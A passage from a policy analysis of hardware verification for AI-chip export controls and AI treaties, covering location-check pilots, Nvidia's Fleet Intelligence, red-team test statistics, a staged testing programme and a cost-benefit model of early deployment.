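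Even the recoveries were slow. Reform took six years after the discovery in Iraq, and the yield dispute lasted 16 years, from the signing of the treaty to its ratification. If the first location checks began in December 2027 and failed a year later, a six-year recovery like the one after Iraq would end in late 2034, between Ansari's two dates for when the window closes. A failure that only delays verification could still use up most of the time in which verification would be useful.

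Five cases can't establish a general rule, and historians tend to write about dramatic episodes. A monitoring idea that was abandoned after one bad trial may never have been written about, which would make recovery look more common than it is. None of the five cases involved a chip sold by the million. Clipper came closest, but only one company sold a full product that used it. Nvidia's mining limiter, which is not one of the five, reached millions of buyers and failed publicly, but Ethereum's move away from mining removed the reason to build a successor, so nobody knows whether buyers would have accepted one.

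A better test would start with a complete list, such as every monitoring device that a government formally proposed in arms control talks between 1950 and 2000. Researchers would record any failures of each device or doubts about it before looking up what happened to its successors. They could then compare how often successors came into use when the earlier device had failed publicly and when it had not. Some of the negotiators from the 1980s and 1990s are still alive, and could say whether an earlier failure changed their minds or only gave them an argument for a position they already held.

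## What pilots and red-team tests can settle beforehand

The American and Soviet governments settled their argument over bomb yields by measuring explosions together, and both sides of the argument over AI chips also say they want tests. The trade associations want a feasibility review before Congress requires anything, while supporters of the Chip Security Act point to trials that have already worked. A pilot puts a mechanism into ordinary use with willing owners, so it can measure faults and running costs but reveals very little about cheating. A red team, a group of specialists hired to defeat the mechanism, tests how well it resists cheating.

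### What people have tested so far

Researchers have shown a delay-based location check working on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Transformer, their landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service anyone can rent, which suggests a verifier doesn't need to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype rudimentary.

Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* lists weaknesses in an initial prototype, apparently the same one. The prototype relies on the host computer's main processor, so an owner could leave the host in Malaysia, send the chip to China, and have the processor answer the timed message on the chip's behalf. Longview suggests signing the reply inside Nvidia's hardware. It also wants researchers to test whether an attacker could extract the signing key and how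 far deliberate delays would distort the location estimate. Neither Transformer nor Longview reports how many chips were in the demonstration or its error rate.

Two other tests used rented GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that recognises a chip by its physical traits instead of a key. It located a B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but an older V100 only to within 298 km. The method suits cooperative hosts, since a dishonest one could add delay or stop answering. In *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS tried attestation on H100s in Google's cloud and found the main steps worked as expected. As a cloud customer, the firm could not open the machine as an owner could.

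Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is by far the largest trial, covering more than 100,000 GPUs by the company's count. Nvidia made the free tool generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require enrolment from all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

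TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during an audit. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

The flexHEG work is much smaller. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in expected grants from a funding round that year, enough to buy about 137 GPUs at $30,000 each. Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million.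 Universities shared about $1 million.

By about early 2026 no flexHEG project was active, according to Forecasting AI Futures, although Earendil and another grantee, TamperSec, were still working on tamper protection. The technical part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides the remaining work into four projects: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, an accurate record of the computation across many chips, and automatic checking of rules. A red team could attack an enclosure on its own, but it can't test the whole system until all four parts exist.

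| Trial | Scale | Adversary | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 location demonstration | Not stated | None reported | The check worked |
| Physical fingerprint and timing | Rented GPUs | Mainly cooperative hosts | Location to within 79 to 298 km |
| Fleet Intelligence | Over 100,000 GPUs | None; customers install it | Number of GPUs covered |
| FlexHEG prototype | One early prototype | None reported | The demonstration worked |

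Longview offered $2 million to $10 million for further work, including paid attacks on existing chips and contests in which some teams build a mechanism and others try to break it. No such contest appears to have published results for a location check yet.

### What a fleet of 100,000 can show

A pilot on a large opt-in fleet is a very good test of reliability. If a verifier timed each of 100,000 chips once a day and one honest reply in 1,000 failed the check, investigators would receive 100 false alarms a day. A laboratory with ten chips would see about one such failure every 100 days and might not notice the problem.

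IAPS proposes that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, and that the verifier flag a chip only when suspicious readings persist for hours or days. An honest chip would fail on three given days in a row only once in a billion tries if daily failures were independent, but they probably aren't, because a poor network route can last for weeks. Only a large fleet would show how often routes stay poor that long.

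The pilot's location would matter too. IAPS cites studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and in the United States with 450. The smuggling routes don't run through either region, and IAPS says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs to be measured. A pilot in South-East Asia would also improve the cost estimates. Avellar and Grunewald report that IAPS estimates under $1 million for developing the firmware and a further $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. That range allows for 100 to 500 servers, according to Transformer, and the pilot would show how many the region needs.

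The same fleet provides little evidence about cheating, because a smuggler has no reason to install the tool. If 1,000 GPUs were smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen last year, they are probably not among the 100,000 enrolled. A year without a detected diversion could therefore mean either that nobody cheated or that the cheaters never enrolled.

Nvidia's new requirement should help a little, since a company with something to hide must now refuse the tool, feed it false data or stop buying from Nvidia. Honest companies have a reason to accept. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for GPUs. Nvidia should therefore publish the number of companies that refuse, along with the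 number of chips enrolled.

With a method from Avellar and Grunewald, the fleet could be used to test for cheating. An official would pick chips at random by serial number, and the owners would have to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from China. If the official asked for 300 of the 100,000 chips and all of them arrived and proved genuine, Nvidia could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the enrolled chips were missing.

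The burden on owners would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs whose operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the owner of a fleet of 100,000 would replace 450 a year. But embassy staff would have to recognise swapped serial numbers and replicas, and the result would apply only to chips in the fleet.

### Thirty failed attacks

If a red team tries 30 times to fake a chip's location and fails every time, the test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above roughly one in ten. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 30 failures would be (1 − *p*)^30, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent.

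A state can try repeatedly, so the last column of the table shows its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts if the true success rate per attempt is the highest the test did not rule out.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate left open | Chance that a state succeeds within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
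| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. If three teams each tried one idea ten times and always failed, the 30 attempts would count as only about three independent ones, and the test could not rule out a success rate of 63 per cent. A state's engineers also share what they learn, so once one finds a method, the rest can use it on every chip where it works.

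States also have more time than friendly testers. Five teams working for 12 weeks put in 60 team-weeks. If they found nothing, and successes come at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 60, or one success every 20 team-weeks. A state with 20 teams working for a year would put in 1,040 team-weeks and could expect 52 successes at that rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the state had less than a 10 per cent chance of success, friendly testers would need to put in about 28 times as much effort as the state and still find nothing.

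A failed red-team attack can't prove that a chip is safe from a state. A successful one is much more informative, because if a small team can break the chip in three months, a state could too. Testers can learn more from a failed attack by starting with advantages that a real attacker would have to work for, such as the firmware's source code, the chip's design documents and a supply of spare chips. Chip makers would have to provide these, and Baker and colleagues found that chip makers rarely hire leading outside experts to attack their products.

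Testers can more easily measure how well a verifier catches violations, because they can plant as many as the budget allows. If the verifier caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least 95 per cent of violations of the same kinds, but the result would not cover kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### A staged programme with pass marks

Several proposals would introduce their measures in stages. CNAS would start with firmware and add tamper protection later. Forecasting AI Futures proposes a similar order and estimates that tamper-evident equipment could be in wide use by about 2030 to 2034 and the most secure hardware by 2033 to 2038. Avellar and Grunewald keep to methods that could work within about a year and would try random returns first in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. IAPS would let a failed check slow a chip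 down only after thorough validation.

None of these plans sets numerical pass marks for moving to the next step. A programme for a firmware location check could set such marks and still meet the Chip Security Act's timetable, if the President signs the Act this month. The dates and marks below are judgements.

| Stage | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Open specification | January–February 2027 | Outside engineers build a working verifier from the document alone |
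| Laboratory attack | March–June 2027 | No team fakes a reply by software alone, and no method learned from an opened chip works on unopened ones |
| Small fleet with planted violations | July–September 2027 | The verifier catches all 59 violations and wrongly flags fewer than one chip in 1,000 a month |
| Independent report | October 2027 | The testers publish every result, including flaws that the maker has since repaired |
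| Limited requirement | December 2027–November 2028 | At least 97 per cent of chips answer, and investigators explain nine in ten of the others within 60 days |
| Wider requirement | From early 2029 | A new laboratory attack every two years finds no unrepaired break |

Engineers already have material for an open specification. Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, proposes a common format for reporting a verified location. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026) describes a proof that a job is running inside an approved zone without revealing its exact coordinates. Both are Internet-Drafts, proposals that engineers circulate before a standard is adopted. The specification should also list everything the check trusts, so that any dependence on the host's processor is obvious before anyone builds the check. MIRI's Naci Cankaya took this approach with *A system overview for near term low trust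 AI compute verification*, publishing it as a draft and asking specialists to point out its mistakes.

Longview Philanthropy thinks verification hardware is most useful against owners who would cheat but fear detection, so red teams in a laboratory should attack the chips as such owners would, trying to avoid detection. They should also try to reinstall old firmware, since Scher and Thiergart suspect that the H100's protection against this is too weak and that a fix may need new chips. Five teams of four, with each person paid at a rate of $400,000 a year, would cost about $1.8 million for 12 weeks. Fifty sample chips would add $1.5 million.

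A small pilot could enrol 3,000 chips from cooperating cloud companies. A separate team would then secretly move some of them, leave hosts behind, copy keys with the maker's help and lease fast private lines. The team could imitate smuggling legally by taking chips from Kuala Lumpur to Manila, which is about as far away as Hong Kong. At roughly 2,500 km, a reply needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur should detect the move. Running all 3,000 chips for three months gives 9,000 chip-months, and three or fewer false alarms would be enough to show a rate below one per 1,000 chips a month.

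Inspectors should be tested on the same planted violations as the location check, because the Act accepts their visits as an alternative. Foster has described a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald cite, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro filled a site with non-working replicas carrying serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. If inspectors missed half the planted violations and the location check missed one in ten, the comparison would make a much stronger case for the check than testing the check alone.

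A limited requirement would most naturally start in the five countries that now need export licences. A year there would show how owners behave when a reply has consequences, which a voluntary trial cannot show.

A guarantee processor would take far longer to build and test than a location check. Longview thinks a dedicated organisation could produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. If that work began in early 2027 and was followed by a year of laboratory attacks and a year of fleet trials, no government could responsibly require the processor before 2031 or 2032. Ansari's pessimistic date for the window closing is also 2032, so waiting for the tests could use up the time available. Funding the prototypes now is the best way to shorten the wait. For a location check, ten months of testing would cause almost no delay, because the Act's final rule would not be due any sooner.

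### How payment terminals and cryptographic modules qualify

Card companies faced a similar problem with payment terminals, which dishonest shopkeepers or thieves can take apart at leisure. Makers now submit new models to approved laboratories. The laboratory rates an attack by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it requires, and scores devising the attack separately from repeating it on another terminal. Approvals also expire, so makers cannot keep selling an old design indefinitely. Tests of AI chips need the same separate scores, because an attack that is hard to devise but easy to repeat is the kind that would help a state with 100,000 chips.

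FIPS 140 is less suitable as a gate. Longview calls the standard's current edition a good starting point but thinks AI chips will need new research. Testing laboratories mostly check a module against a fixed list of requirements, and the government's review of their reports has at times taken more than a year, longer than the whole ten-month programme.

Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers disclosed that a code library from the German chip maker Infineon had for years produced weak keys, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Chips with the library had passed both FIPS 140 and another major certification scheme. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Laboratories had tested the chips against known attacks, and this one was new. For AI chips, certification should be one part of a wider requirement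 that includes regular new tests by people free to try any attack.

### Keeping a trial from becoming a delay

A testing programme without dates could easily become the delay tactic that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suspects. A chip maker could deliver samples late, dispute each result and ask for another round. The Fund complains that opponents demand proof from a deployment they oppose, but that complaint is weaker against a small trial with a published end date.

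Congress or the Commerce Department could set the dates and the consequences of each result in advance. If the check passed a stage, the next would start automatically. If it failed, the maker would get 90 days to repair it and one retest. In the meantime, exporters would have to use the Act's other methods, such as on-site audits, at their own expense. A maker that didn't deliver chips or firmware on time would fail the stage. A company would then gain nothing by stalling, because its customers would have inspectors in their buildings instead of a signal every few days.

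The automatic step should always trigger inspections, never an untested feature. If the department itself missed a date, for example by hiring the laboratories late, a rule that then switched on the location check would cause the harm that critics of haste fear. Inspections can fail too, as the Singapore and Super Micro cases suggest, but they do not add flaws to the chips.

Inspectors are scarce, however. Avellar and Grunewald propose private auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit, but no such system exists for chip exports. The department would need to start setting one up in January, alongside the specification, or the fallback would not be credible.

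Political pressure can also push the other way, towards passing a weak result. The department can guard against both by publishing the pass marks before the first test and choosing the testers itself, without giving the chip makers or the bill's supporters a veto. A laboratory attack finished in June 2027 would be in time for the department's first report to Congress, which the June text of the Act requires 210 days after signature.

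## How bad an early failure must be for waiting to be better

Even after careful testing, the first verification feature might fail in public. Whether a government should take that risk depends on what the feature would achieve before a better one is ready, and on how much a failure would hurt the better one's chances. A short calculation can compare the two. Most of its inputs are guesses, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast, but readers can replace any number they disagree with and see whether the answer changes.

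### The comparison

One unit of value is a year of verification that works fully. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *q* is the quality of the early mechanism, from 0 (useless) to 1 (works fully).
- *t* is the number of years before a sound mechanism could replace it.
- *f* is the chance that the early mechanism fails publicly.
- *L* is the expected value of the later, sound mechanism.
- *d* is the fraction of *L* that a public failure would destroy.

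The early mechanism gains *q* × *t* units and puts *f* × *d* × *L* units at risk. Ignoring other downsides, acting early is better when *q* × *t* is greater than *f* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose the early mechanism has a quality of 0.4 and runs for three years, so it is worth 1.2 units. Suppose the later one would have a quality of 0.9, stay useful for six years and have a 0.6 chance of adoption, so its expected value *L* is 0.9 × 6 × 0.6 = 3.24 units. If the early mechanism has a 0.5 chance of failing publicly, and a failure would reduce *L* by a fraction *d*, the expected loss is 0.5 × *d* × 3.24, or 1.62 × *d*. Acting early is then better if *d* is below 1.2 ÷ 1.62, or about 0.74. If the early mechanism's quality is only 0.1, it is worth 0.3 units, and *d* must be below about 0.19.

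| Chance of public failure | Limit on *d* if *q* = 0.4 | Limit on *d* if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Above 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

A limit above 1 means that acting early wins whatever the damage, because a failure cannot destroy more than the whole of *L*.

The limits are easier to judge as years of delay. If a failure delays the later mechanism but its useful life still ends on the same date, each year lost out of six adds about 0.17 to *d*. At a 0.5 chance of failure, acting early is better if the delay is shorter than about 4.4 years when *q* is 0.4, but only about 1.1 years when *q* is 0.1. The reform of nuclear safeguards after Iraq took six years, and a delay that long would make waiting better at either value of *q*.

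Testing first is often better than either choice. If tests shortened *t* by six months and cut the chance of public failure from 0.5 to 0.2, the limit for the weaker mechanism would double to 0.39, and deploying the stronger one would be better than waiting, whatever the damage.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

| Quantity | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.4 or 0.1 | Timed replies can tell Tokyo from Shanghai, but no trial has measured how many smugglers they catch | Guess |
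| *t* = 3 | The Chip Security Act could require a first mechanism in December 2027 and enhanced ones by December 2030 | Based on the bill's dates |
| *f* = 0.5 | Researchers have broken related products; red-team tests could narrow the range | Guess |
| *d* | Five historical cases, none involving a chip sold by the million | Guess |
| Later quality of 0.9 | No working prototype of the more ambitious designs | Guess |
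| Six useful years | Estimates of when chip-making will spread | Loosely supported |
| 0.6 chance of adoption | Depends on what governments want in the 2030s | Guess |

The two values of *q* roughly match the two uses of verification. AI Frontiers argued that even an imperfect location check helps export enforcement by giving officials an early signal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the precision of a timed reply at about 50 miles, which is enough for most borders, so *q* depends more on how many smugglers can fake a reply than on precision. If extracting a chip's key is cheap, 0.4 is too generous.

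For a treaty on AI development, 0.1 may be generous too, because a location check cannot show what a chip is computing.

*L* also depends on the type of agreement. Harack and colleagues, who analysed possible AI agreements, judge that states could already verify a pact to pool resources for a shared goal, so a chip scandal would put little of that pact's value at risk. A scandal could put much more at risk for rules on data-centre computing, which they think could become verifiable within a few years if states make a serious effort. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Progress in that dialogue would be a reason to raise the 0.6.

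Six useful years may be too many. They would run from the end of 2030 to about 2036, Ansari's optimistic date for the end of the window, but on Ansari's slowest schedule a new mechanism would not be widespread until 2034. With two useful years, *L* falls to 1.08, and the stronger early mechanism is the better choice even if a failure destroys all of it. However, the window limits when governments can require features, and chips sold before it closed could keep reporting for years afterwards.

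The formula overstates the early mechanism's value by counting all three years even when the mechanism fails. If failures came halfway through the three years on average and left the mechanism useless, its value would drop from 1.2 units to 0.9 and the limit on *d* from 0.74 to 0.56. A firmware flaw that the maker can repair within weeks would reduce the value much less.

### Costs to owners and lessons from failure

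Harm to chip owners reduces the gain from acting early. Acting early is then better when *q* × *t* − *h* is greater than *f* × *d* × *L*, where *h* is the harm in the same units. Converting the harm into these units requires a price per unit, which is another guess. Suppose a government would pay $1 billion for a year of fully working verification.

A location check that cost $100 million for a million exported chips would then subtract 0.1 units, lowering the limit only from 0.74 to 0.68 for the stronger mechanism and from 0.19 to 0.12 for the weaker one. Requiring Nvidia's protected mode on the same chips would cost far more. If it slowed them as much as it slowed the main Blackwell training test, the lost computing would be worth about $3.5 billion, or 3.5 units. That is nearly three times the value of the stronger early mechanism, so a government should not require protected mode for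 this purpose even if it were certain never to fail.

Handling keys more carefully at the factory would probably cost little per AI chip. An Infineon director told Semiconductor Engineering that doing the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon decided against it, but an extra $3 would hardly matter on a $30,000 GPU.

A permanent flaw in the chip is the extreme case. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, a hundred times the value of the stronger early mechanism at the assumed price. Governments would probably not pay that and would go back to inspections.

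*h* could be negative for some owners, since O'Gara and colleagues expect location reports to make it easier to show that chips have not been diverted.

The damage *d* can also be negative, if engineers learn enough from a failure to make the later mechanism better or more likely to be adopted. Suppose a failure raised *L* by a fifth. The early mechanism would then be worth 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 3.24, or about 1.5 units. But a red team can teach many of the same lessons privately, so this is a weak reason to sell an untested feature.

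Success might also help later mechanisms, but the formula ignores this. If a public success raised the later mechanism's chance of adoption from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected gain would be 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 units, and the limit on *d* would rise from 0.74 to 0.91.

### False confidence and a rival's response

A secretly broken mechanism can be worse than nothing, because the verifier may rely on its false reports to license more chips or cancel inspections. The formula leaves this out, since it gives a broken mechanism a value of zero at worst. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a secret break, and each year of false confidence does 0.8 units of harm. The stronger mechanism's average yearly value is then 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is no higher than the weaker one's, and the limit on *d* falls to 0.19.

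Most of that loss comes from what the verifier gave up. If it had kept its inspections and licensing limits, a secret break would cause it roughly no loss, the average would be 0.3, and the limit would be 0.56. Officials can therefore start an early mechanism more safely if they don't relax any controls in return for its reports until it has caught violations that testers planted.

Perfect chips could also mislead a verifier that did not know where all the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, a treaty covers only the computing that its members choose to show. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million.

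Satellites reliably find data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below that size. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. At full speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in 28 hours, and 100 would reach it in about four months. A government that saw only valid reports from declared chips could be confident in the treaty while hidden chips reached that limit.

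The formula also leaves out a rival's response. An early American requirement might push foreign buyers towards Huawei. Transformer described this risk in 2025, when China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. If a shift to Huawei shortened the later mechanism's useful life from six years to five, *L* would fall to 2.7 and the limit on *d* would fall from 0.74 to 0.49.

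Waiting also gives a rival time to stock up on chips that lack any verification feature, which the later mechanism would never cover. If stockpiling cut the later mechanism's quality from 0.9 to 0.75, but only when Washington waited, acting early would be better no matter how much damage a failure did. Nobody knows which response would be stronger. Some purchases would escape either policy. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, and a location check on Nvidia's exports would not have covered them.

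### Six layers of verification

The calculation so far assumes that verification relies on a single mechanism. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers, each a way to check compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Change to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
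| On-chip security features | Chips sign records of their own work | Built in at the factory; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data that chips exchange | None for weaker versions; the strongest need redesigned parts next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices reveal undeclared work, and trusted chips re-run samples of declared work | None |
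| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | None |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | None |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | None |

The last three need no new hardware, so governments could start them soonest. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well they would work, while Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

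Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers misses a given violation 40 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all six miss it about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.4^6). Without the on-chip layer, the other five all miss it about 1 per cent of the time (0.4^5).

Backup of this kind makes an early on-chip mechanism both less useful and less dangerous. The three layers that rely on people would together miss 0.4^3, or 6.4 per cent, of violations. An on-chip mechanism could add value only in those cases, so its early gain and later value both shrink to 6.4 per cent of their former size. The limit on *d* therefore stays at 0.74, but the early gain falls to 0.077 units. The cost to owners does not shrink, so a location check costing 0.1 units would no longer be worth having early. An early check is worth more in export enforcement, which has fewer alternatives because a smuggler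 will not let anyone attach sensors or interview staff.

### When the layers fail together

The 0.4 per cent figure holds only if the layers fail independently. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program tended to fail together. Safety engineers use the term beta factor for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, 2026).

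Suppose each layer misses 40 per cent of the time and the beta factor is a quarter, so that a shared event makes every layer miss at once in 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent, each layer misses independently one time in three, which keeps its overall miss rate at 40 per cent. The chance that all six miss is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^6, or about 10.1 per cent.

| Layers in use | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared failure |
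|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Three | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Five | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Six | 0.4% | 10.1% |

A small, heavily automated project could plausibly evade several verification methods at once. Taps and sensors cannot monitor a site that nobody has found. AI research leaves few traces because it needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many people being involved. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs.

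The verifier could also cause several layers to fail together by using similar AI models to analyse their evidence. *Who Audits Whom* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. If the six layers were equivalent to only two independent ones, they would all miss a violation 16 per cent of the time.

Layers can also strengthen each other. Altering a chip's design takes many people, and any of them could blow the whistle, which makes tampering with the on-chip layer riskier. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification alongside the joint body, so that a mistake by one analyst would not mislead everyone. It also provides for challenge inspections, which can be used to follow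 up a tip about a site without monitoring devices.

The arithmetic applies separately to each way of cheating. A government can lie about a declared training run, use declared chips for undeclared work, or hide a data centre, and it will choose whichever it is least likely to be caught doing. If the layers together caught 99 per cent of the first two violations but only 60 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful government would hide a data centre and escape 40 per cent of the time, even if on-chip reports improved.

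If a treaty already has five verification layers, adding an on-chip layer would cut the chance of a complete miss by only about a quarter of a percentage point, from 10.4 to 10.1 per cent. Halving the chance of a shared failure from 10 to 5 per cent would cut the chance of a complete miss to 5.6 per cent without any new chips. For a treaty with that many layers, spending money on finding hidden sites would probably do more good than spending it on a rushed chip feature.
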